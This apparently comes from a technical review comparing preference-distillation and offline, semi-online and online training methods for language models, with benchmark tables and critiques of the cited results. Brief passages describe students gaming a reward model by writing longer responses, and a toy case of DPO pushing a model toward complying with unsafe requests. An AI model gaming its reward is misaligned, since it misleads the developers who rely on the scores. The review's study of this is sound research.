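Kwon and colleagues also measured accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. With HelpSteer2, TVKD averaged 41.4% and DPO 41.2%. With DPO-MIX-7K, TVKD averaged 41.6% and DPO 35.5%, but almost five points of that gap came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The DPO student scored 0.6% on it and the much larger DPO-trained teacher 4.2%, while the fine-tuned student scored 29.5%. The DPO models' low scores may reflect the format of the answers more than the models' knowledge.

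### Did the student learn the teacher's values?

There is some evidence that TVKD moved the student's values toward the teacher's. Kwon and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the teacher's values and each student's on preferred responses from the training set. The divergence was 1.202 for the TVKD student, 3.5% lower than the DPO student's 1.245.

In an answer about photosynthesis, the three tokens that brought the largest increases in value were "sunlight", "chlorophyll" and "capture" for both the TVKD student and the teacher. The DPO student's top three were different. This is only one example, and the difference in KL divergence is small, so neither result shows that learning the teacher's values caused the higher scores.

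### Comparing other teacher signals

Kwon and colleagues replaced the value with five other teacher signals to test whether log-probabilities conflict with the dataset. Margin accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. AlpacaEval here compares each student with the TVKD student.

| Teacher's signal | Depends on the chosen token | Margin accuracy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
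|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Yes | 18.3% | 3.61 | 37.2% |
| Log-probability | Yes | 18.3% | 3.43 | 32.5% |
| Highest probability | No | 28.9% | 3.79 | 36.1% |
| Gap between the two highest probabilities | No | 30.2% | 3.90 | 48.8% |
| Average logit | No | 30.2% | 3.45 | 49.4% |
| Value (TVKD) | No | 30.2% | 3.97 | 50.0% |

Kwon and colleagues take the lower margin accuracies of the first two signals as evidence that they conflict with the preference data. But every signal in the table scored far below the 50% expected from random guessing. In a separate comparison, summed log-probabilities identified the preferred response 19.6% of the time, averaged log-probabilities 19.7% and the change in value 25.8%.

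If these numbers are correct, TVKD's signal also disagrees with most of the labels. TVKD would then give less weight to most pairs than DPO does, and it's not obvious why that should help. But the numbers could come from a calculation error. If the software reversed the sign of the rewards, log-probabilities would agree with about 82% of the labels and the value with about 70%, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. Counting ties as errors could also lower the scores. Three different signals have exactly the same margin accuracy, 30.23%, which is odd. These figures are therefore poor evidence about which signals conflict with the dataset.

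The MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores don't depend on this calculation, and log-probabilities did worst on both tests. But the tests don't cleanly separate the two kinds of signal. On MT-Bench, the average logit did about as badly as log-probabilities and worse than DPO, which scored 3.70. On AlpacaEval, the highest probability did slightly worse than the chosen token's logit. Kwon and colleagues conclude that a theoretical guarantee is not enough for good results.

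The signals also differ in size. The summed log-probabilities of two responses can differ by tens, while the value term depends only on where each response ends. The same $\alpha$ could therefore give log-probabilities much more influence. Kwon and colleagues do not report adjusting $\alpha$ for each signal, so log-probabilities may have performed poorly partly because the teacher's influence was too strong.

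### How much depends on the teacher?

Kwon and colleagues tried three kinds of teacher with HelpSteer2. One was trained only with supervised fine-tuning, one was also trained with DPO, and one was a publicly released instruction-tuned model. For comparison, the last row shows the student trained with ordinary DPO and no teacher.

| Teacher | Reward model, DCKD | Reward model, TVKD | MT-Bench, DCKD | MT-Bench, TVKD |
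|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-trained | −1.46 | −1.21 | 3.51 | 3.98 |
| Fine-tuned only | −1.70 | −1.46 | 3.38 | 3.73 |
| Instruction-tuned | −1.68 | −1.56 | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| **None (DPO)** | **−1.22** | | **3.77** | |

TVKD beat DCKD with every teacher, which Kwon and colleagues interpret as robustness to the teacher's quality. But with the fine-tuned teacher, TVKD scored lower than ordinary DPO on both MT-Bench and the reward model. With the instruction-tuned teacher, it scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench but lower on the reward model. A developer without a good preference-trained teacher might do just as well with DPO.

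Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy or badly wrong value estimate could interfere with training and lead to a worse policy. They did not test weak or mismatched teachers.

### What the comparison leaves out

Training TVKD takes little compute. It took two and a half to three hours on four RTX 4090s, which are consumer GPUs. Kwon and colleagues say that methods with an extra round of rollouts also need more storage, but they don't report running times for those methods.

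None of the competing methods generated new responses as the student changed. For GKD and sequence-level distillation, the student or the teacher generated one response to each prompt, and training reused those responses. ADPA also used a single round of student responses, as in its original form. For DPKD, Kwon and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in using the dataset's preferred and rejected responses instead of new ones from the teacher and student. They note that the results may differ from those of the original methods.

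TVKD beat the other methods under offline conditions, but Kwon and colleagues did not compare it with fully online training. GKD's score of 3.52 on MT-Bench with DPO-MIX-7K, for example, comes from applying its loss to fixed responses. The score doesn't measure how well a student would do if it kept writing new responses for the teacher to score.

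## What goes wrong when a student learns from responses it did not write?

Training on a fixed dataset takes little compute, and the data stays the same even if the student gets worse. But the student isn't trained on the text it will produce in use, so it may not learn to recover from its own mistakes. The dataset may also provide no information about many of the responses the student could write, and DPO can make such responses more likely even while its loss keeps improving.

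### Errors that compound

A student that trains on a teacher's text learns to predict the next token after a prefix that the teacher wrote. In use, it continues its own text, so one odd token can lead to a prefix unlike anything in its training data, where another error is more likely. Yu, Li and Zhang (2025) point out in *Language Model Distillation* that many distillation methods amount to behaviour cloning, or copying an expert's actions, and share its weakness to compounding errors. For language models, researchers call this problem exposure bias.

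Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compare two bounds on the damage. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing at most 1, and the student departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ per step. Write $J$ for the expected total cost, $\pi$ for the student and $\pi^*$ for the expert. The bound depends on where we measure $\epsilon$:

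$$\text{on the expert's states: } J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon \qquad\qquad \text{on the student's states: } J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the squared term. If the student never recovers from its first error, an error at step $t$ makes all the remaining steps wrong. Longer tasks make a first error more likely and leave more steps for it to affect. The table shows the expected number of bad tokens when $\epsilon$ is 0.1%.

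| Response length | Lost after the first error | Recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 19 | 0.2 |
| 400 tokens | 71 | 0.4 |
| 800 tokens | 250 | 0.8 |

The linear bound helps only if $u$ is small, which requires an expert that can recover from the student's mistakes. Ross and colleagues note that $u$ can grow with $T$ in the worst case, and then the linear bound is no better than the first. Language model teachers don't always recover, and as we saw, a teacher given text stuck in a loop will often continue the loop.

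Their algorithm, DAgger, gets the student to practise on its own states:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first student learns to copy it.
2. The student performs the task, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken at each state the student reached.
3. A new student trains on all the examples collected so far, and the process returns to step 2.

GKD applies the same idea to text, with the teacher's token probabilities in place of the expert's actions.

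The quadratic bound may be too pessimistic for language models. It starts from an error rate per step, whereas language models train on a log-probability loss that adds up over a whole response. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves that training on this loss bounds the distance between the student's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories, and that the bound depends on the number of examples but not on their length. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the performance gap between student and expert grows only in proportion to $T$. The result assumes that the student can represent the expert exactly, which a small student usually can't.

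### Responses that the dataset leaves out

DPO's loss is computed only on the responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the dataset compares only A with B. The table shows two students.

| Student | A | B | C | Reverse KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 2.10 |

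Both students are twice as likely to write A as B, so they have the same DPO loss. But the second student almost always writes C, which nobody has judged. RLHF would penalize the second student heavily, because it estimates the KL penalty from responses the student writes during training.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn this into a condition on the data. They assume that the dataset's responses come from the reference model. The dataset then has global coverage if some constant $C$ satisfies

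$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to be sure of reaching the best policy. Global coverage means that no policy can give a response more than $C$ times the probability the reference model gives it, which holds if the reference model gives every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. Online RLHF needs only local coverage, which applies the same limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. They also prove that a DPO-trained policy can end up at an infinite reverse KL from the reference model, even though DPO's derivation starts from a penalty on that divergence.

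Local coverage can still be a strong requirement. Under Song and colleagues' formula, a policy with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference model could give some response a probability of 10%, about 22,000 times the probability under the reference model. The guarantee for RLHF is useful only if such ratios stay reasonably small.

Real preference datasets fall far short of global coverage, and *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to cover enough for the strongest models.

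One remedy is to restore only the missing KL penalty. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and estimates the penalty from fresh student responses. This takes little extra work because nobody has to rank the fresh responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, HyPO beat DPO in GPT-4 comparisons and kept the student closer to the reference model. It also beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

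A teacher's token probabilities also widen coverage, because at each position in a dataset response the teacher scores every possible next token, including those that never appear in the dataset. But the teacher does not score the text that would follow those tokens, so the added coverage extends only one token beyond the dataset response at each position.

### When both responses become less likely

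The DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. Researchers call it likelihood displacement when the preferred response becomes less likely.

It can happen because a model's responses share internal features. Suppose a user asks for something unsafe, and the dataset labels a polite refusal as better than a rude one. A toy student's answer depends on a single number $h$, its firmness. The probabilities of a polite refusal, a rude refusal and compliance are proportional to $e^{h}$, $e^{2h}$ and $e^{-h}$. The student starts at $h=1$, and $\beta$ is 1.

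| $h$ | Polite refusal (preferred) | Rude refusal (rejected) | Compliance | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 71% | 4% | 0.69 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.31 |
| −1 | 11% | 4% | 84% | 0.13 |

This student can favor the polite refusal only by becoming less firm. The loss falls at every step, but the student ends up complying with the unsafe request 84% of the time.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found this kind of failure in real language models. Training them to refuse unsafe prompts moved probability from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. The cause was pairs whose two responses were too similar. The paper derives a score for this similarity, called centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), which compares the model's internal representations of the two responses. Removing the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the failure.

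Displacement isn't always harmful. If both responses in a pair are poor, a good student should make both less likely and write something better. Song and colleagues show that shared features can help DPO find good responses missing from the dataset. Without shared features, DPO can raise the probability of bad ones. The loss looks the same in either case, so developers have to check what the student writes.

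### Importance weights

Statistics has a standard correction for data from the wrong source. If another model $\mu$ wrote the responses, we can recover an average over the student's own responses by weighting each one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\,f(y)\right]$$

A response's importance weight is the probability that the student would write it divided by the probability that the other model would. If the student would write a response 6% of the time and the other model would write it 2% of the time, that response counts three times.

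The weights become useless on long text because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the student finds each token 1.05 times as likely as $\mu$ did, the weight for 200 tokens is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. With a per-token ratio of 0.95, it is about 0.000035. If one response in a batch of 128 has a weight of 17,000 and the rest have a weight of 1, that response accounts for 99% of the total weight. The weighted average is still correct in theory, but estimating it would take an enormous number of responses.

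Importance weights also require $\mu(y\mid x)$. Preference datasets rarely include it, and developers can't compute it for a commercial model that returns only text. Weighting also can't add responses that $\mu$ never generates, so it doesn't solve the coverage problem.

### Weighted preference optimization

*WPO* (2024) proposes weighted preference optimization, which keeps the idea of weighting but gives up the exact correction. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight $a$ that is larger when the current student is more likely to write the two responses:

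$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[a(x,y_w,y_l)\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The update treats $a$ as a constant. It gives more weight to pairs that the student might have produced, to imitate on-policy training with a fixed dataset.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that WPO's weight contains the numerator of the importance ratio but not the denominator, so it would be a true correction only if the model that wrote the responses had given them all equal probability. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments.

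Gao and colleagues also included WPO in their comparison of preference methods. WPO uses no teacher and no new responses, yet it gave a 1-billion-parameter student a much higher AlpacaEval win rate than DPO did, at 39.4% versus 33.2% with one dataset and 48.7% versus 39.3% with the other.

WPO still compares only the two responses in each pair, so training can make both less likely. The weight may limit this drop, because a pair has less influence as the student becomes less likely to write its responses.

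### Distribution-corrected distillation

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, apply a similar idea to fine-tuning on a teacher's text. Their method, DISCORD, weights each token separately, so nothing multiplies up over the response. It also keeps every weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)+q(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

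When the student and teacher assign a token the same probability, its weight is 0.5. If the teacher assigns 0.9 and the student 0.1, the weight is 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the parts of the teacher's text that the student could plausibly generate.

The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter teacher answered mathematics questions correctly. The first row is the untrained student, given the same reasoning instructions as the teacher.

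| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Omni-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 60.2% | 81.1% | 29.8% | 28.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 58.0% | 83.5% | 31.0% | 26.5% |
| Fine-tuning with DISCORD | 62.6% | 83.0% | 31.7% | 29.5% |
| GKD (online) | 62.8% | 83.6% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the student did worse on MATH500 than with the instructions alone. DISCORD nearly matched GKD there, using 3.12 GPU-hours to GKD's 49.56. It gained nothing on GSM8K, where solutions are shorter. We'd expect this if errors compound over the length of a solution.

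A more direct test also supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues gave trained students partial solutions to continue, each 32 to 256 tokens long and written by the untrained student. The ordinary student's continuations diverged further from the teacher's as the partial solutions got longer, while the DISCORD student's divergence stayed about the same. On MATH problems that both students solved, 75% of the ordinary student's solutions stated more than one final answer, compared with none of the DISCORD student's.

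The exact formula may matter little. The plain per-token ratio scored 61.2% on MATH500, and the clipped ratio scored 62.0%. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

DISCORD is also only a partial correction. Its weight depends on how likely the student is to choose a token after the teacher's prefix, but not on how likely the student is to reach that prefix. It also gives the least weight to the tokens on which the student and teacher differ most, and some of those may be what the student needs to learn from the teacher.

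### The DCKD and ADPA losses

Gao and colleagues compared training on other models' text with training on the student's own text, within a single study of preference distillation. Both of their methods start with a teacher trained with DPO, $q_{\mathrm{DPO}}$. DCKD uses only the preference dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DCKD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) + \alpha\big[D(q_{\mathrm{DPO}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)(y_w) + D(q_{\mathrm{DPO}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)(y_l)\big]$$

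The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response. The others are forward KL divergences, summed over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. They train the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point in both responses, so DCKD never directly lowers the probability of the rejected one. Because the loss depends on matching these probabilities rather than on widening the gap between the two responses, the student can't reduce it by making both ever less likely, as it can with DPO.

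ADPA also uses the teacher as it was before DPO, $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and a response $\hat y$ that the initial student wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADPA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w) - \gamma \sum_{t}\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid \hat s_t)\,\log\frac{q_{\mathrm{DPO}}(a\mid \hat s_t)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid \hat s_t)}$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the prompt plus the first tokens of $\hat y$. At each position, the student gets a higher reward by moving probability to tokens that DPO made more likely in the teacher.

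Suppose DPO changed the teacher's probabilities for three tokens as follows.

| Token | Before DPO | After DPO | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.69 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.69 |

The teacher still gives A the highest probability, but C has the highest log ratio. Alone, the second term would move all the student's probability to C. The fine-tuning term counteracts this, and the balance between them depends on $\gamma$. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a reward model's scores rose as $\gamma$ increased to 3 and fell at higher values.

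The log ratios can also be turned into a target for the student to copy. A student trained to choose the token with the highest ratio won 41.8% of comparisons with ADPA, while one trained to match a softmax of the ratios won only 28.2%. The softmax may have done poorly because it gives similar probabilities to all tokens whose probabilities DPO left unchanged, even unsuitable ones.

### What the two methods achieved

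The table shows preference results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. GPT-4 was the judge, and AlpacaEval compares each model with the ADPA student. Kwon and colleagues used a different judge, so their scores aren't comparable with these.

| Model | MT-Bench, DPO-MIX-7K | MT-Bench, HelpSteer2 | AlpacaEval, DPO-MIX-7K | AlpacaEval, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
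| Fine-tuning only | 3.34 | 3.13 | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| DPO | 3.40 | 3.38 | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| WPO | 3.68 | 3.51 | 39.4% | 48.7% |
| DCKD | 3.50 | 3.44 | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| ADPA | 3.88 | 3.62 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ADPA+ (DCKD, then ADPA) | 4.02 | 3.99 | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Teacher | 6.26 | 6.38 | 81.7% | 90.3% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that DCKD and ADPA both consistently beat the alternatives. Their results don't support this for DCKD, because WPO, which uses no teacher, beat it in every column. ADPA did better, but its lead was less consistent with other students. With a 7-billion-parameter student and the DPO-MIX-7K dataset, it scored 4.53 on MT-Bench, below DCKD's 4.96. ADPA+ had the best MT-Bench score for all four students on both datasets. Matching the teacher's probabilities on existing text therefore seems to work best as preparation for training on the student's own text.

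They also trained a student with PPO, using the same two teachers to compute the reward. In one version, the student received a log ratio as the reward for each token it chose. In the other, it received only the total, at the end of the response. Both versions included the same fine-tuning term as ADPA. The token-level version won 40.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons with ADPA, and the version with a single final reward won 27.7%. ADPA's scores were also steadier during training.

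ADPA's success may seem surprising, since it trains on fixed responses while PPO trains on fresh ones. Gao and colleagues attribute it partly to ADPA's richer signal and partly to the stability of offline training. At each position, ADPA can compare all the teacher's likely tokens at once, while PPO has to sample a token to get its reward. The experiment changed both the signal and the training method, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

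### Whose text should the teacher score?

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the ADPA loss and changed only the source of $\hat y$. They used a 1.8-billion-parameter student and the DPO-MIX-7K dataset. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval against ordinary ADPA.

| Text that the teacher scored | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Preferred responses from the dataset | 30.6% |
| Rejected responses from the dataset | 49.1% |
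| Teacher's responses | 30.5% |
| Student's own responses | 50.0% |

Gao and colleagues explain that a student learns best from the kind of text it will have to continue when it is used. This fits the poor results from training on the teacher's responses and the preferred ones. But other models also wrote the rejected responses, which did as well as the student's own, as the 0.9-point difference is within the margin of error.

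Perhaps rejected responses resemble what a small student writes, because they tend to be the weaker answers and a 1.8-billion-parameter model also writes weak answers. We could check this by measuring the probability the student assigns to chosen and rejected responses, but Gao and colleagues don't report those probabilities.

Rejected responses may also be useful because they contain mistakes. The fine-tuning term already trains the student on the preferred response, so scoring that response again adds no new prefixes. The teacher's own text adds new prefixes but probably few errors. A rejected response adds prefixes that contain mistakes, and the teacher's log ratios there show which next tokens would be better. The student therefore gets practice in recovering from mistakes, which behaviour cloning does not provide. An ablation of DCKD supports this idea. Students of three sizes trained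 without the rejected responses won 38% to 40% of comparisons with the full method.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need flawed text that the student is unlikely to write. They would also need more students and datasets, since this experiment had only one of each.

### Rejected responses from smaller models

Cai and colleagues varied the rejected responses directly, but in DPO and on tasks with correct answers. Their students, Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, first learned from GPT-4o's solutions to 75,752 programming problems, then trained with DPO on another 24,248. The preferred response was always a correct GPT-4o solution and the rejected one a failed attempt, and the researchers varied only which model wrote the failed attempts.

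The table shows the share of sampled programs that passed all tests on 5,000 new problems. The second column is for students trained on the same preferred responses without any rejected ones.

| Student | No rejected responses | Student's own failures | Best smaller model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3% | 52.7% | 58.5% (0.5B) |
| 14B | 60.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% (3B) |
| 32B | 64.5% | 63.1% | 65.5% (7B) |
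| 72B | 65.0% | 65.1% | 67.5% (7B) |

Every smaller model that Cai and colleagues tried was a better source of rejected responses than the student itself. Three of the four students did worse after training on their own failures than after training with no rejected responses. The smaller models also needed less compute to write the failures, an estimated 0.9% to 50% of what a model of the student's size would need. The difference in scores was smaller when each student gave only its single most likely answer. The 72-billion-parameter student then scored 68.0% after training on its own failures and at most 68.6% after training on a smaller model's. Most results in mathematics also favored the smaller models, though the differences on MATH-500 were small.

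Cai and colleagues suggest that a trained student's failures are too close to being right. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A good student's failed attempt might return the right answer except when every number is negative, when it returns zero. Making that program less likely also penalises most of the correct solution. A program that returns the smallest number differs from the correct solution in the part that matters, which is the choice of number to return.

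One experiment tested whether a failed response's probability under the reference model affects what the student learns from it. It sampled eight failures per problem from one source model and chose among them by that probability, keeping only problems where the chosen failures passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source and a 14-billion-parameter student, the student scored 63.1% with less likely failures and 61.9% with more likely ones. Less likely failures gave the higher score for every source model.

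But a rejected response doesn't help just because it is unlikely. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 60.9% when the rejected responses were gibberish of the same length, no better than with no rejected responses. It scored 61.7% with failed programs whose tokens had been shuffled, and 62.0% with failed programs from other problems. The student apparently learns something just from seeing code as the rejected response.

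This resembles likelihood displacement, which also occurs when the two responses are similar. But Cai and colleagues tracked the responses' probabilities during training and found that these did not explain the ranking of the sources. Displacement may be part of the explanation, but they haven't shown that it is.

These results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues', but the two methods use the student's text differently. In ADPA, the teacher guides the student at each point in the text, and many of the student's tokens may be fine. DPO trains the student away from the whole response. The student's own text could therefore be useful for guidance in ADPA but work poorly as the rejected response in DPO. The tasks also differ, since Gao and colleagues measured preferences and Cai and colleagues measured whether code worked.

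A similar tension exists with WPO, which favors pairs that the student is likely to write. The best rejected responses may be ones that the student is neither very likely nor very unlikely to write. Under the 14-billion-parameter reference model, the average token had a probability of about 0.92 in the student's own failures and 0.76 in those of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's failures were therefore less likely, but their tokens were still fairly probable for the student.

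### Preferred responses that the student finds unlikely

The preferred response raises a different problem. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) studied whether students could learn from responses a teacher wrote during its own reinforcement learning. Developers usually throw these away and have the finished teacher write new ones. In one mathematics run, the teacher had already written about 240,000 solutions, each marked as right or wrong, so developers could form preference pairs from them without generating more.

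Students fine-tuned on randomly chosen correct solutions scored 1.95 points lower in mathematics and 4.44 points lower in coding than students fine-tuned on new solutions from the fully trained teacher. DPO on random pairs helped some students but left Gemma-2-2B about as accurate as before training. DPO generally failed for the students that gave the preferred responses the lowest probability.

Suppose a preferred response has 20 tokens and the student gives each a probability of 0.001. Training raises each to 0.01, which makes the response $10^{20}$ times as likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, DPO then gives it a 99% chance of being preferred over the rejected response, even if the rejected response's probability hasn't changed. The DPO loss is almost zero, so learning from this pair nearly stops, although the student would write the preferred response only about once in $10^{40}$ attempts.

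Tiwari and colleagues got better results by dividing the saved solutions into two groups. They first fine-tuned the student on problems that the teacher always solved, then trained it with DPO on problems that the teacher sometimes solved, starting with the easiest. For each problem, they picked the correct and incorrect solutions to which the teacher assigned the highest probability, because students tend to assign high probability to the same ones. Compared with a student trained on new solutions, this student's average score was within 0.37 points in mathematics and 0.89 points higher in coding. Reusing saved solutions also avoided generating 58 million tokens for mathematics and 18 million for coding.

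The fine-tuning stage mattered most for the students that had failed. It raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH500 from 4.3% to 17.1%. It changed accuracy by at most 3 points in either direction for students that already assigned high probability to the preferred responses. Zephyr, which trained on preferences, also needed fine-tuning before DPO.

This is compatible with Cai and colleagues' finding that less likely rejected responses work better. All their students had already learned from the teacher's solutions, so the preferred responses were probably familiar. The two studies suggest that DPO works best when the student could plausibly write the preferred response and is somewhat less likely to write the rejected one. But Tiwari and colleagues also always chose the most likely incorrect solutions, and they didn't test the two choices separately.

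DPO may not be worth using for the weakest student, Gemma-2-2B. Fine-tuning alone, on the correct solutions to which the student assigned the highest probability, beat the two-stage method by 4.7 points with one teacher and 1.1 points with another. However, the student must first score every saved correct solution.

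## How fresh must the training responses be?

Weighting and careful selection make old responses more useful, but the student can also generate new ones from time to time. Freshness is a matter of degree, and we can measure it by counting how many times the student is updated between generating a response and training on it.

| When the student writes responses | Age of the responses, in updates |
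|---|---|
| Once, before training | 0 at the first update, 999 at the thousandth |
| Every 100 updates | 0 to 99 |
| In batches that each serve four updates | 0 to 3 |
| Before every update | 0 |

The number of updates since a response was generated is only a rough measure of its freshness, because a student with a high learning rate can change more in ten updates than one with a low learning rate does in a hundred.

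### How online data become stale

Much of the training that researchers call online is slightly off-policy. Suppose the student generates 256 responses and then trains on them in four groups of 64, updating its weights after each group. Only the first group is exactly on-policy. The student has already been updated three times when it starts training on the last group.

Generating and training in parallel makes the responses older by the time the student trains on them. If generating a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, doing one after the other takes 100 seconds per batch. With enough hardware to do both at once, a batch takes 60 seconds, but the generator has to start the next batch before the student has trained on the current one. With four updates per batch, the responses are then between four and seven updates old. If a teacher has to score each batch before training,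 that adds another batch of delay.

### Why did online preference training do better?

It isn't obvious that online training should beat offline DPO, because the new responses usually add no new human judgements. In the usual online setup, they are ranked by a reward model that was trained on the same fixed pairs that DPO uses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether the new responses help anyway.

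The experiments used T5 models, which are now old. An 11-billion-parameter preference model relabelled four datasets of response pairs and served as the ground truth. The offline student, with 770 million parameters, trained on the relabelled pairs. The online student generated its own pairs, and a smaller preference model, trained on the relabelled data, ranked them. Both students used the same squared-error loss, which is related to DPO's. At a given KL divergence from the starting model, the online student generally won more comparisons, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets.

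Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online responses are more varied | Train offline on the online run's responses, in shuffled order | Little improvement, except on chatbot conversations |
| The fixed responses are poor | Train offline on responses from the finished online student | Win rate stayed low |
| The online judge ranks pairs more accurately | Compare students' ranking accuracy with the quality of their writing | The judge was more accurate, but accuracy did not predict quality |
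| The loss pushes rejected responses down | Fine-tune on preferred responses only | Gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The student is too small | Use students of 3 and 11 billion parameters | Gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative about freshness. Training on the saved responses in their original order reproduces the online run, because the student sees each response at the point when it would have generated it. When the order is shuffled, the student trains on responses from earlier or later versions of itself. The data are the same, so the drop in quality comes from the order. Performance fell only when the shuffling went beyond a certain point, so online preference training seems to tolerate slightly old responses.

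The order of the training responses mattered less when the loss only made preferred responses more likely. Training on shuffled responses then worked about as well as training online.

Tang and colleagues also looked for better offline data. Offline training worked best when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model, or when both were close to what it would write. Pairs from two much-improved students helped little, even though the responses were better.

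### Refreshing the responses every few updates

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested setups between fully offline and fully online training, which they call semi-online. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses from a copy of the model, and synced the copy with the current weights every 5, 10 or 100 updates. Their offline student also trained on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but these were all written with the initial weights. The comparison therefore isolates freshness, whereas many other comparisons also change which model wrote the responses.

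They ran the experiment once for preferences and once for mathematics. For preferences, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. For mathematics, software checked the answers. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard use an AI judge to measure preferences, while Math500 counts correct answers. GRPO, in the last row, is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for its prompt.

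| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4 judge) | Arena-Hard (GPT-4o judge) | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | Unstable | Unstable | 58.9% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7% | 49.8 | Not tested |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

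Online DPO beat offline DPO by 30 points on AlpacaEval 2, and refreshing every ten updates recovered 95% of that gain. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform similarly, and most of their results support this. The exception is Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, where refreshing every ten updates recovered only 39% of the gain, though refreshing every five recovered 95%.

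Refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked well for mathematics but made preference training too unstable to use. The preference runs had only 1,000 prompts, which the student went through every 32 updates, so it would have seen each prompt about three times between refreshes. The two tasks also used different training settings. The right interval probably depends on how fast the student changes and how often prompts repeat.

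The students partly learned to score well with the reward model. Their responses to ordinary requests grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. To compensate, Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints, and AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for length. Online training on preferences alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%.

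Developers can also try to make better use of the fixed pairs. In work on the gap between offline and iterative alignment, Zhang and colleagues train the student to match a separate preference model's scores, much as Fisch and colleagues do. This improves the labels, but the responses are still as old as before.

### Writing the responses once

Semi-on-policy distillation trains on responses that are among the stalest. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao and colleagues compared it with ordinary on-policy distillation for 17 teacher-student pairs, using models of 1.5 to 235 billion parameters. They trained only on mathematics, and their tests counted correct answers.

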